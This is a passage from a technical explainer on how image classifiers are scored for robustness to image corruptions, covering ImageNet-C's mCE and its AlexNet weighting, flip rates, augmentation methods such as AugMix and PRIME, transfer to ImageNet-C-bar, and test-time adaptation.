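That conclusion depends on measuring the loss in percentage points. AlexNet labels 56.5% of clean photographs correctly, so it can lose at most 56.5 points, while ResNet-50 can lose up to 76.1. Another measure is the share of its clean accuracy that a network keeps on corrupted images, which Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) use as their robustness score in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*. AlexNet keeps about 37% and ResNet-50 about 51%, so by this measure robustness improved a lot. It seems safer to say that ResNet-50 gained about as many points on corrupted images as on clean ones,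 and to leave open whether that counts as robustness "in itself".

Because of the same ceiling, relative scores can favor weak models. The package that Croce and colleagues distribute with RobustBench lists an ordinary ResNet-50 with 76.7% accuracy on clean images and 39.5% on ImageNet-C. A wider network trained to resist attacks has 68.6% and 36.1%. The second network is worse on both kinds of image, but its accuracy drops by 32.6 points, compared with 37.2 for the first. Another ResNet-50, trained only on photographs repainted in the style of artworks, starts at 60.1% and drops by 20 points to 39.9%, almost the same as the ordinary network's accuracy on ImageNet-C. A program that guesses randomly among the 1,000 labels is wrong 99.9% of the time on every version of the images, so it has a perfect relative mCE of zero.

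### What dividing by AlexNet does to the score

Hendrycks and Dietterich write that "any baseline will do". Any baseline does produce a usable ratio, but the choice affects which models come out ahead, because it fixes the weight of each corruption. With $\bar E_c$ for the average error over the five severities, the mCE is

$$\mathrm{mCE}^f=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\frac{1}{\bar E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_c}\,\bar E^f_c$$

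The mCE is a weighted sum of the model's errors, with the largest weights on the corruptions where AlexNet did best. One point of error on brightness counts 1.6 times as much as one point on impulse noise. In the relative mCE, the denominators are 13.0 points for brightness and 48.8 for impulse noise, so brightness counts nearly four times as much. These weights come only from AlexNet's errors, although one could defend a heavier weight for brightness because bright daylight is more common than bit errors.

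A small denominator can also let one corruption dominate the average. SqueezeNet, a compact network about as accurate as AlexNet on clean images, has a relative Corruption Error of 229 on JPEG compression. Without it, SqueezeNet's relative mCE would be 110 instead of 118. ResNet-50's two highest values, 146 for elastic transformation and 132 for JPEG, are also for corruptions that AlexNet handled fairly well. Without them, ResNet-50's relative mCE would be 99.8, just below AlexNet's. Also excluding brightness, which has the smallest denominator, raises it to 103. The rise from AlexNet's 100 to ResNet-50's 105 therefore depends too much on which corruptions are included to show that robustness declined, but the broader finding that the relative score changed little still holds.

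Researchers have changed the baseline in several ways while keeping the name of the score. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) gives the formulas with an unspecified baseline model in place of AlexNet. *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (Lopes, Yin and colleagues, 2019) reports two versions of the score. The first uses AlexNet as the baseline and the released JPEG files. The second uses the paper's own ordinary ResNet-50 as the baseline and 12 corruptions without the extra compression. On the first, the ordinary ResNet-50 scores 75.3 and a ResNet-50 trained with patches of noise scores 71.4. On the second, the same two networks score 100 and 87.2. A reader who took the 87.2 from one paper and the 75.3 from another would wrongly conclude that the noise training had done harm.

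*Exploring Corruption Robustness* (2021) does not divide by AlexNet's errors, because the networks it compares are built so differently from AlexNet. It also uses only severities 2 and 5, and states that the resulting "mCE" is not comparable with published ones. Papers that do use AlexNet as the baseline may still use different sets of AlexNet errors. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that groups have used slightly different processing, names the paper that its AlexNet errors come from, and reports the undivided average error next to the mCE. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) lists its AlexNet errors to six decimal places so that others can repeat the calculation.

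How the images are prepared also affects a model's score. RobustBench used to resize and crop the ImageNet-C files before testing, although they were already the right size. When Croce and colleagues removed this step in May 2022, the top two models changed places.

Scores also vary by chance from one training run to another. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes 50 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. Their clean accuracy was 75.9%, give or take 0.11 points, but the variation was about ten times as large on some ImageNet-C tests. Retraining the same model may therefore erase a one-point gap on one corruption.

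### What an average hides

Giving every corruption type equal weight does not give every kind of damage equal weight. Three of the 15 types are noises and four are blurs, and a model that copes with one noise tends to cope with the others. Laugros and colleagues measured this overlap. For two corruptions $c_1$ and $c_2$, they train one network, $m_1$, partly on images with $c_1$, a second, $m_2$, partly on images with $c_2$, and a third, "std", on clean images only. With $R^m_c$ for the share of its clean accuracy that network $m$ keeps under $c$, the overlapping score is

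$$O_{c_1,c_2}=\max\left\{0,\ \frac12\left(\frac{R^{m_1}_{c_2}-R^{\mathrm{std}}_{c_2}}{R^{m_2}_{c_2}-R^{\mathrm{std}}_{c_2}}+\frac{R^{m_2}_{c_1}-R^{\mathrm{std}}_{c_1}}{R^{m_1}_{c_1}-R^{\mathrm{std}}_{c_1}}\right)\right\}$$

The first fraction compares how much training on $c_1$ helps against $c_2$ with how much training on $c_2$ itself helps. The second makes the same comparison with $c_1$ and $c_2$ swapped. Two identical corruptions score 1, and two corruptions score 0 if training on either one doesn't help against the other.

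The eight corruption types that overlapped most were the noises, the blurs and pixelation. Laugros and colleagues then scored four ResNet-50 networks, which other groups had trained for robustness, separately on these eight types and on the other seven. All four had improved more on the overlapping eight. In one network, a noise-based training method called ANT cut the average Corruption Error from 81 to 60 on those eight, but only from 73 to 68 on the other seven. When a method helps against noise and blur, the benchmark therefore counts most of the improvement several times.

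Two simple corruptions overlapped with none of the 15. One paints a border of a single shade around the picture, and the other covers part of it with a plain square. Three of the four "robust" networks did worse than the ordinary ResNet-50 on both. With the square, ANT's Corruption Error was 71, compared with 63 for the ordinary network.

A model's average accuracy can also rise while its accuracy under one corruption falls sharply. Ford and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with mild Gaussian noise and tested it on CIFAR-10-C. Its average accuracy was 81.2%, up from 76.3% with ordinary training. But its accuracy under reduced contrast fell from 92.2% to 58.9%, and under the most severe contrast reduction it fell from 85.7% to 19.4%. Under the strongest fog, it fell from 76.6% to 38.0%.

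A plausible reason, given by Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019) in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, is that training on noise makes a network rely less on fine detail and more on broad areas of light and dark, which fog and low contrast alter. For a car that has to drive in fog, the network with the lower average would be the better choice.

### Mean accuracy and worst-case accuracy

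RobustBench uses plain average accuracy, which avoids the uneven weighting caused by the AlexNet baseline because each point of accuracy counts the same under every corruption. Hendrycks and Dietterich point out that their formula gives the plain average when the baseline is always wrong. As with any average, a gain on noise can still offset a loss on fog.

A model can also be scored by its accuracy on its worst corruption. A different model can come first on each of the three measures. Suppose three models have the same clean error and are tested on a small benchmark that contains only brightness and Gaussian noise. The baseline is AlexNet's actual error, 56.5% on brightness and 88.6% on Gaussian noise, but the three models' errors are invented.

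| Model | Error, brightness | Error, noise | Mean accuracy | mCE | Accuracy on worst corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 76% | 47% | **69.4** | 24% |
| B | 42% | 60% | **49%** | 71.0 | 40% |
| C | 50% | 54% | 48% | 74.7 | **46%** |

Model A has the best mCE because the score gives extra weight to brightness, where A is strong. B has the highest mean accuracy. C is the safest choice for someone who expects mostly noise or does not know which of the two corruptions to expect.

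Worst-corruption accuracy, like the mean, can hide a large loss on one corruption. In the experiment by Ford and colleagues, the ordinary network did worst under frosted glass blur, at 51.1%, and the noise-trained network did worst under contrast, at 58.9%. The noise-trained network therefore scores higher on both measures, even though it lost 33 points under contrast. Only separate results for each corruption show that loss. Croce and colleagues publish such results for RobustBench, including each severity.

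A stricter measure scores each image by its worst case. *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations* (Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2023) uses it to test models on manipulations like those people use to sneak forbidden pictures past content filters. The benchmark keeps three manipulations out of training, and a model gets credit for an image only if it labels all three altered versions correctly. This imitates a person who tries several tricks until one works.

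For a set of corruptions $C$ and $n$ test images, the two worst-case measures are

$$\min_{c\in C}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\big(f(c(x_i))=y_i\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{c\in C}\mathbf 1\big(f(c(x_i))=y_i\big)$$

The first score is the model's lowest accuracy under any single corruption, while the second is the share of photographs it labels correctly under every corruption. The two formulas for adversarial robustness in the background section differ in the same way. If each of three corruptions makes the model mislabel a different two photographs out of ten, the first score is 80% and the second is 40%. Adding corruptions to a benchmark can only lower the second score or leave it unchanged, so it is comparable only between models tested on the same set of corruptions.

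Averaging over images can also mislead. Stimberg and colleagues merge some of ImageNet's categories into 16 broad ones. Dogs make up more than half of the resulting images, so a classifier that recognised every dog and nothing else would be almost 53% accurate. They therefore give each broad category equal weight.

### ImageNet-P and the flip rate

Unlike the scores described so far, which compare a model's answers with the correct labels, Hendrycks and Dietterich's companion test, ImageNet-P, compares the answers with each other. For each validation photograph, it has sequences of about 30 frames in which the picture changes very slightly. The ten kinds of change include sliding sideways one pixel at a time, tilting, rotating, brightening, changing scale, noise, blur and snow. Every frame still looks like a good photograph, so a dependable model should give the same answer throughout.

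With $m$ sequences of $n$ frames each, and $x^{(i)}_j$ for frame $j$ of sequence $i$, the flip probability for one kind of change $p$ is

$$\mathrm{FP}^f_p=\frac{1}{m(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=2}^{n}\mathbf 1\Big(f\big(x^{(i)}_j\big)\ne f\big(x^{(i)}_{j-1}\big)\Big)$$

A model's flip probability is the share of steps in a sequence at which its top answer changes. In the noise sequences, each frame has its own fresh noise, so the model's answer is compared with its answer for the clean first frame instead of the previous one. Dividing the model's flip probability by AlexNet's gives its flip rate, and averaging the flip rates over the ten kinds of change gives the mean flip rate.

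When the scale changes, ResNet-18's prediction differs between consecutive frames 15.6% of the time, or almost five times over 30 steps, even though the images are nearly the same. AlexNet's figure is 23.5%, so ResNet-18's flip rate is $15.6/23.5$, or 66%. On brightness sequences, even AlexNet's prediction changes at only 4.9% of the steps.

A model can be more accurate than another on corrupted images but less steady in its predictions. VGG-19 has a worse mCE than ResNet-18 (88.9 against 84.7) but a better mean flip rate (66.9 against 72.8). ResNet-50 does better than either on both measures, with a mean flip rate of 58.0.

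For applications that show several suggestions, Hendrycks and Dietterich add a top-5 distance. It counts how many places the five highest-ranked labels move between frames, and stops counting once a label has left the top five. Swapping the first two labels adds 2 to the distance, replacing the fifth with the sixth adds 1, and reversing all five adds 12. The two measures can give different results. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, improved VGG-19's mean flip rate from 66.9 to 65.1 but worsened its mean top-5 distance from 78.6 to 80.5.

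Neither measure uses the correct labels. A change from a wrong answer to the right one counts as a flip, and a model that gave every image the same label would have a flip probability of zero. The mean flip rate is therefore useful only alongside a measure of accuracy.

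## What raises the score

Researchers have achieved a lower mCE than ResNet-50's 76.7 mainly by using a different network or altering the training images. By 2021, altering the training images alone had reduced ResNet-50's mCE to 51.3. Much of that gain depends on how closely the altered images resemble the test images, and it shrinks on other kinds of corruption.

### Network design and size

In 2019 Hendrycks and Dietterich compared ResNet-50 with newer designs that had also trained only on clean photographs.

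| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9 | 66.4 | 84.6 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

DenseNet-121, in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block, makes more mistakes than ResNet-50 on clean photographs but has a lower mCE, so clean accuracy can't explain its advantage. Size also helps. In ResNeXt networks, which run many small transformations side by side and add up the results, the larger ResNeXt-101 has a clean error only 1.9 points below ResNeXt-50's, but its mCE is 6 points lower. Hendrycks and Dietterich suggest that larger networks are more robust because they have more capacity and redundancy. Shrinking a network had the opposite effect. A compact CondenseNet with a clean error of 26.3% had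 an mCE of 80.8, and an even smaller one had an mCE of 84.6.

Multiscale networks gave a modest gain. They process coarse and fine versions of the picture together throughout, whereas most networks build up a view of the whole picture layer by layer. Hendrycks and Dietterich tried two, Multigrid and MSDNet, which had mCEs of 73.3 and 73.6 and slightly worse clean error than ResNet-50. Multigrid did especially well under noise.

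Cleaning up a damaged picture before the network sees it can make results worse. Hendrycks and Dietterich used a standard denoising method, non-local means, which averages pixels that have similar surroundings. They set its strength from an estimate of the noise in each image, which should have left clean images almost unchanged. The mCE rose from 76.7 to 82.1. They suggest that the method probably removed fine detail from images that had no noise, and that this slight blurring hurt results on the other corruptions more than the denoising helped. Evening out the contrast within small regions of each image worked better. After five epochs (passes through the training set) on images treated this way, ResNet-50's mCE was 74.5.

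### Training on altered images

Data augmentation, or training on altered copies of the training images, has produced larger gains. The benchmark's rules discourage training on the 15 test corruptions, so these methods use other alterations.

Stylized ImageNet, by Geirhos and colleagues, consists of training photographs repainted in the styles of other pictures, which makes texture an unreliable clue and pushes the network to rely more on shape. Training on ordinary and stylized photographs together lowered ResNet-50's mCE to 69.3. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) reports that it also raised the clean error from 23.9% to 27.2%.

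Their own method, AugMix, uses simple operations such as rotating, shifting and posterising, which reduces the number of colour levels. They left out changes of contrast, brightness, colour and sharpness because these overlap with the test corruptions. For each training photograph $x$, the program does the following:

1. It draws three chains, each made of one to three random operations at random strengths.
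2. It applies each chain to the photograph and averages the three results, with random weights $w_1,w_2,w_3$ that add up to 1.
3. It blends this average with the original, using a random number $m$ between 0 and 1:

$$x_{\mathrm{mix}}=m\,x+(1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3}w_i\,\mathrm{chain}_i(x)$$

4. It repeats the first three steps to make another copy.

The blending produces varied images without letting them drift too far from the photograph, which a long chain of operations can do.

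The network then labels the original and both copies, which gives three sets of label probabilities, $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$. Training minimises

$$L(p_0,y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{JS}(p_0,p_1,p_2),\qquad \mathrm{JS}=\frac13\sum_{j=0}^{2}\mathrm{KL}(p_j\,\|\,M)$$

where $M$ is the average of the three sets. The usual loss $L$ compares only the answer for the original photograph with the correct label $y$. The added term, called a consistency loss, penalises disagreement: $\mathrm{KL}(p_j\|M)$ sums $p_j\log(p_j/M)$ over the labels and grows as $p_j$ moves away from the average. The constant $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

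Suppose the only labels are cat and dog, and the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for the original, 0.9 for one copy and 0.3 for the other. The average is 0.7, and JS is about 0.19. If all three probabilities were equal, JS would be zero, even if the answer was wrong.

AugMix lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 80.6 to 68.4 and its clean error from 23.9% to 22.4%. The baseline mCE of 80.6 is higher than the 76.7 in the 2019 paper, although the baseline clean error is the same in both. AugMix also made predictions steadier, lowering the mean flip rate on ImageNet-P from 57.2 to 37.4.

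Hendrycks and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately on CIFAR-10-C. Ordinary training gave an error of 26.9%. Random chains of operations reduced it to 17.0%, adding blending reduced it to 13.1%, and adding the consistency loss reduced it to 11.2%. Most of the gain therefore came from the variety of the training images.

#### Noise

Ford and colleagues found that training on noise hardly improved accuracy on the stored ImageNet-C files. They trained a network from scratch, with noise of varying strength on every image. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) reported a much larger gain in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*. They started from a different network, an already trained ResNet-50, added Gaussian noise to only half the images in each batch, and tuned the noise strength. The best standard deviation was about 0.5, higher than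 the 0.38 of ImageNet-C's severity 5. Accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 49.4%, with almost no loss on clean images.

Gaussian noise is one of the test corruptions, so Rusak and colleagues also reported accuracy on the 12 corruptions other than noise, which rose from 42.3% to 47.1%. These figures imply that accuracy on the three noise corruptions rose from about 27% to 59%, which accounts for roughly three-fifths of the overall gain. The gain of almost five points on the other 12 is still useful, since training included none of them.

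Adversarial noise training (ANT) replaces Gaussian noise with noise designed to cause as many classification errors as possible. A small network generates the noise, and training alternates between this network and the classifier. The generator doesn't receive the image as input, so it can't tailor the noise to a particular photograph as an ordinary attacker would. The classifier also trains on noise from earlier rounds so that it stays robust to it.

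One version of ANT uses noise that is correlated between neighbouring pixels. It reached 50.4% accuracy on all 15 corruptions, compared with 48.3% for AugMix. When the noise corruptions are excluded, AugMix leads with 50.4% to ANT's 47.0%. Combining ANT with stylized photographs gave 52.6% on all 15 corruptions and 50.6% without noise, which is 4.3 and 0.2 percentage points above AugMix.

#### DeepAugment and PRIME

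DeepAugment alters images by running them through image-to-image neural networks after disturbing the networks' weights. This produces distortions that would be hard to program by hand. The method requires two large additional networks, and the altered images have to be made before training starts.

Modas, Rade and colleagues (2021), in *PRIME*, wanted similar variety from simpler ingredients. PRIME uses random filters, smooth random warps and random changes to the colour values. For each family, the program draws alterations that are as random as possible for a given strength and smoothness. It then chains and blends them much as AugMix does. The colour change is

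$$x'=x+\sum_{n}\beta_n\sin(\pi n x)$$

where $x$ is a colour value and the $\beta_n$ are random numbers. When $n$ is large, two almost equal colour values can move by very different amounts, so a smooth patch of sky can come out grainy.

Modas and colleagues left out additive noise because most benchmarks disallow it in training, but the colour changes have much the same effect. In a test on 100 ImageNet classes with a smaller network, training with colour changes alone raised accuracy from 27.3% to 67.4% under noise, but only from 48.6% to 52.6% under blur.

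Modas and colleagues compared the methods on the full ImageNet-C, all with ResNet-50:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on ImageNet-C | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 38.1 | 76.7 |
| AugMix | 77.5 | 48.3 | 65.3 |
| DeepAugment | 76.7 | 52.6 | 60.4 |
| PRIME | 77.0 | 55.0 | 57.5 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8 | 58.1 | 53.6 |
| DeepAugment and PRIME | 75.5 | 59.9 | 51.3 |

The best combination lowered clean accuracy by less than one point and raised accuracy on corrupted images by almost 22 points. When Modas and colleagues increased the strength of PRIME's alterations, accuracy on corrupted images rose at first while clean accuracy fell slightly, but past a certain strength both declined.

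### How much of the gain carries over

In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) questioned whether leaving the test corruptions out of training is enough to make the test fair. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with one basic operation at a time, overlaying several altered copies of each picture as AugMix does, and tested them on motion blur, which none of the networks had seen. Those trained with geometric operations such as shifting still did much better than the ordinary network, while colour operations gave no benefit. The likely reason is that overlapping shifted copies of a picture look very much like motion blur.

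To measure this resemblance, Mintun and colleagues used the last hidden layer of an ordinary network, which describes an image $x$ as a list of numbers $\hat f(x)$. They describe an alteration $t$ by the average change it causes in that list:

$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\big]$$

The *minimal sample distance* between a training method and a corruption is then

$$d=\min_{a\in A}\big\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_c[f(c)]\big\|$$

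Here $A$ is a large sample of the method's alterations (100,000 in the experiments), and $\mathbb{E}_c$ averages over random versions of the corruption. The measure uses the closest alteration in the sample because a few good examples can be enough to keep error low. Networks trained on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur had low error under impulse noise unless almost none of their training images contained it.

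They then trained networks with each of the 512 possible combinations of nine basic operations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so networks trained on images more similar to the corrupted ones generally made fewer mistakes. Brightness was a clear exception, perhaps because the distance measure describes it badly.

If the gains depend on the augmentations resembling the test corruptions, they should shrink on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues wrote 30 new corruptions and selected the ten farthest from ImageNet-C by a related distance measure. The new set, ImageNet-$\bar{C}$ ("C-bar"), includes checkerboards, concentric waves and sparkles. They adjusted the strengths so that an ordinary ResNet-50 had about the same error on both sets, and they chose the corruptions before checking how the augmentation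 methods performed. The table gives ResNet-50's average error on each set and how many points each method reduced it by.

| Training | Error, ImageNet-C | Error, ImageNet-$\bar{C}$ | Gain, ImageNet-C | Gain, ImageNet-$\bar{C}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | | |
| Patches of noise | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| ANT | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
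| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

AugMix and DeepAugment, which alter training images in many ways, kept more than half of their gains. Training on patches of noise, the method of Lopes and colleagues, kept only an eighth. The remaining gains varied widely between corruptions. DeepAugment with AugMix roughly halved the error on one speckle-like noise and cut the error on a wave pattern from 79% to 48%. Those two corruptions account for about 6.5 points of its 9.4-point gain, and on sparkles it did no better than ordinary training.

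Mintun and colleagues also tested five models that did not rely mainly on augmentation, and three of them did better on ImageNet-$\bar{C}$ than on ImageNet-C, so the new set isn't simply harder. But resemblance between the augmentations and the corruptions probably doesn't fully explain the smaller gains. Training on stylized photographs also lost most of its gain, even though these photographs look like none of the corruptions. The gains would probably have shrunk somewhat anyway, because researchers had developed these methods with ImageNet-C as the target.

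A defender of augmentation can reply that it is meant to teach useful invariances, which are changes that the network learns to ignore. If training on overlapping copies teaches a network to cope with motion blur, the network is better at handling motion blur, whichever program made its training images. Modas and colleagues treat resemblance between augmented and corrupted images as a goal. They made 100 altered versions of each of 1,000 photographs and measured how close the nearest version came to each corrupted copy. PRIME's images came more than twice as close as AugMix's, which Modas and colleagues suggest is a likely reason for PRIME's better score.

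Mintun and colleagues found that training a network on one kind of image alteration helped it handle others that looked similar, and that adding unrelated alterations did little harm. Training on a broad mixture might therefore protect a network against many corruptions that nobody has thought to test.

The reply defends the training methods well, but it does not make the score a valid measure of how a model handles unfamiliar damage. A network trained on near-copies of motion blur may still fail under glare. Mintun and colleagues recommend treating corruptions like any other data, with some types for development and very different ones for the final test. They consider Hendrycks and Dietterich's four validation corruptions too similar to the test set.

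### Scores and methods in 2026

The gains above date from 2021 or earlier, and general improvements in training have since raised robustness considerably without targeting corruptions. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, report scores for ResNet-50 with a modern recipe that trains for 600 epochs instead of 90 and includes random alterations, blends of two photographs and other refinements. Its mCE fell from 76.7 with the older recipe to 66.5 on ImageNet-C, and from 79.4 to 66.1 on ImageNet-$\bar{C}$, so the gain carried over fully, unlike those that Mintun and colleagues had studied. ConvNeXt-base, a newer convolutional network, scores 53.6 and 53.1 on the two benchmarks with the same kind of recipe.

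Yang and colleagues then tried to improve these networks from the inside. A *computational pathway*, in their terms, is everything that happens between the image and one channel of a given layer. In the first layer this is just one small filter. They measure how sensitive a pathway is to a corruption $h$ by

$$\frac{\|P(x)-P(h(x))\|}{\|x-h(x)\|}$$

which is the change in the pathway's output $P$ divided by the change in the image. In a trained ResNet-18, the share of features that stayed steady fell from layer to layer. When they switched off half of the first layer's pathways and retrained only a final classifier, the network lost less accuracy under corruption if the steadier half remained.

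One method changes the network's first layer early in training. It keeps the half of the filters that respond most steadily to corrupted images and replaces the rest with rearranged copies of that half. To make each copy, it shuffles the filter's channels and then flips or transposes its weights. In the main experiments, the new set of filters stays fixed while the rest of the network trains.

For ConvNeXt-base, this lowered the mCE from 53.6 to 50.7 on ImageNet-C and from 53.1 to 50.1 on ImageNet-$\bar{C}$, while clean accuracy fell from 84.0% to 82.9%. For ResNet-50 with the older recipe, the mCE fell by 4.3 points on ImageNet-C and by 1.2 on ImageNet-$\bar{C}$.

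These gains warrant some caution, first because the method chooses its filters using images with altered contrast and added noise, which overlap with the test corruptions. In a trial with ResNet-18, using these images raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 32.9% to 34.9%, while using solarised images, with inverted bright pixels, raised it only to 33.8%. Second, results varied from 34.2% to 37.6% across eight random seeds. All eight beat the ordinary network, but the range is wider than the typical gain.

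The ConvNeXt-base score of 50.7 is almost the same as the 51.3 that ResNet-50 reached with DeepAugment and PRIME five years earlier. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 75.5% on clean images to 59.9% on corrupted ones. ConvNeXt-base's fell from 82.9% to about 60%, an estimate made by multiplying its published Corruption Errors by AlexNet's errors. The newer network is more accurate on clean images, but its accuracy drops about seven points more on corrupted ones.

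More training data can lower the error further. Mintun and colleagues' 2021 comparison included a ResNeXt-101 pretrained on a much larger collection of loosely labelled images. Its average error was 38.1%, slightly below the roughly 40% implied for the 2026 ConvNeXt-base, but they tested it on images without the extra JPEG compression. Large web collections may contain many blurred and compressed pictures, which makes such scores harder to interpret.

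In *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared a ResNet-18's internal representations of clean and corrupted images over the course of training. In the first layers, the two were most similar early on and then diverged, which suggests that further training on clean photographs may have made these layers more sensitive to corruption.

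Freezing ResNet-50's first layers early in training raised its accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 42.5%. A second method, which returns those layers to an earlier state later in training and then lets them change only very slowly, raised accuracy from the same baseline to 43.1%.

Their own tests cast some doubt on this explanation. They froze the first layers of a ResNet-18 at different points, from the start of training to epoch 40. Every setting beat the ordinary network, and earlier freezes did slightly better, even though the first layers have learned nothing at the start of training. The benefit may therefore come mostly from preventing these layers from fitting clean photographs too closely, whether or not they have already learned something robust.

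Two other results fit the pattern that Mintun and colleagues described. When Yang and colleagues combined AugMix with the return to an earlier state, the mCE improved from 71.7 to 68.9 on ImageNet-C but worsened from 74.0 to 75.1 on ImageNet-$\bar{C}$. The pathway method, applied to a network trained with AugMix, gained 4.7 points on ImageNet-C but lost 0.6 on ImageNet-$\bar{C}$.

### Adapting to the test images

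A model can also adjust itself to corrupted images after training. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which subtract a mean from the signals passing through and divide by a standard deviation. Ordinarily these statistics come from the training images. Fog or noise shifts the signals, so the old statistics no longer fit. Steffen Schneider and colleagues showed in 2020 that recomputing them on corrupted images reduces the error. Modas and colleagues write the update as

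$$\hat z=\frac{N}{N+n}\,z_s+\frac{n}{N+n}\,z_t$$

where $z_s$ is a statistic from training, $z_t$ is the same statistic from $n$ corrupted test images, and $N$ controls how much weight the old value keeps. With $N=16$ and eight test images, the new value gets a weight of one third. No correct labels are necessary.

On a 100-class version of ImageNet-C, updating the normalization statistics with just eight images raised a PRIME-trained network's accuracy from 71.6% to 75.3%. Replacing the old statistics entirely with ones from 400 images raised an ordinary network's accuracy from 49.7% to 63.9%. The ordinary network had learned nothing new about recognising objects, so much of its original loss must have come from badly scaled signals.

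TENT, a method that Dequan Wang and colleagues presented in 2021, goes a step further. It also adjusts the scale and offset that each normalisation layer applies afterwards, in the direction that lowers the entropy of the predictions:

$$H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$$

Entropy is high when the network spreads its probability over many labels and zero when it puts all of it on one. Confident predictions tend to be correct more often, so making the network more confident can also make it more accurate. But confident predictions can still be wrong, and a network that gave every picture the same label with complete confidence would have zero entropy.

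In *Suppress and Diversify*, Yang and colleagues compared eight adaptation methods on a stream of severity-5 images. Recomputing the statistics gave 31.5% accuracy, and TENT gave 37.3%. The best method, RMT, reached 42.2%, or 44.2% when combined with the paper's pathway method.

Adaptation scores belong in a separate table because the model has used the corrupted images to adjust itself before or while labeling them. They measure how quickly a model can adjust to a series of similarly damaged images, rather than how a finished model copes with unfamiliar damage. ImageNet-C makes adapting easy because it provides 50,000 images with the same corruption at the same severity. A car driving through fog for an hour gets a similar series, but a website that receives one blurred photograph, then a noisy one, then a heavily compressed one does not.

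## What the score predicts for today's models

Researchers run ImageNet-C hoping that a model that scores well will also handle images that nobody damaged on purpose. In tests, methods that help with artificial blur also help with real blurry photographs, but they do little when the photographs' contents change. Models trained on web images raise another problem, because they have probably already seen plenty of blur and compression.

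### Effective robustness

A good score on new images, like a low mCE, may only mean that the model is more accurate on all images. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Rohan Taori and colleagues accounted for this by first working out how much accuracy a model would normally lose on the new images.

They took 78 models with ordinary ImageNet training, plotted each model's accuracy on the new images against its accuracy on the standard ones, and fitted a line. (Before fitting, they rescaled every accuracy $a$ to $\log\frac{a}{1-a}$, which spreads out values near 0% and 100%.) The line gives $\beta(x)$, the accuracy on new images that one would expect from a model with standard accuracy $x$. The *effective robustness* of a model $f$ is the amount by which it beats this expectation:

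$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the standard test and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the new images. The relative mCE compares every model's drop with AlexNet's. Effective robustness compares it with the drop of ordinary models that are equally accurate on clean images, which is a fairer comparison.

A training method can still raise effective robustness while making the model worse everywhere. Taori and colleagues therefore add *relative robustness*, which is just the change in accuracy on the new images when one applies the method:

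$$\tau(f')=\mathrm{acc}_2(f')-\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$$

with $f$ the original model and $f'$ the one with the new training. A useful method needs both numbers to be positive. Training against attacks often fails this test. On a set of video frames where a model had to label every frame in a short stretch correctly, attack-resistant models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But the ResNet-50 models among them had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points, so an ordinary ResNet-50 would have been the better choice.

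The full study covers 204 models in 213 test conditions. The artificial changes include stylised images, adversarial attacks and 38 corruptions. The natural changes come from seven sets of unaltered pictures, including video frames, photographs of objects in varied scenes, and ImageNetV2, the second test set that Recht and colleagues built.

On ImageNetV2, the line fits the ordinary models almost perfectly. Most models with special robustness training also lie on it, meaning they do only about as well as their clean accuracy predicts. Taori and colleagues then measured the correlation between effective robustness to corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNetV2. It was only 0.24, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. For robustness to attacks, the correlation was −0.05.

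More varied training data was the main exception. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 categories scored 2.1 points above the line, and several networks trained on a billion Instagram images scored up to 1.5 points above it. These gains are small for so much data, and they were not reliable, since a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images fell slightly below the line. When Taori and colleagues trained models on as little as a thirty-second of ImageNet, accuracy fell but the models stayed on the line, which suggests that the number of images matters less than their variety.

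The figure of 0.24 is less surprising given that ImageNetV2's photographs come from the same source as the originals, so few of them are likely to be foggy, noisy or badly blurred. Learning to ignore noise doesn't help a model on images without noise. The study is strong evidence against a single, general robustness that any hard test would measure, but it doesn't establish whether ImageNet-C predicts how models handle real blur and bad weather.

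### Real blur, artworks and shopfronts

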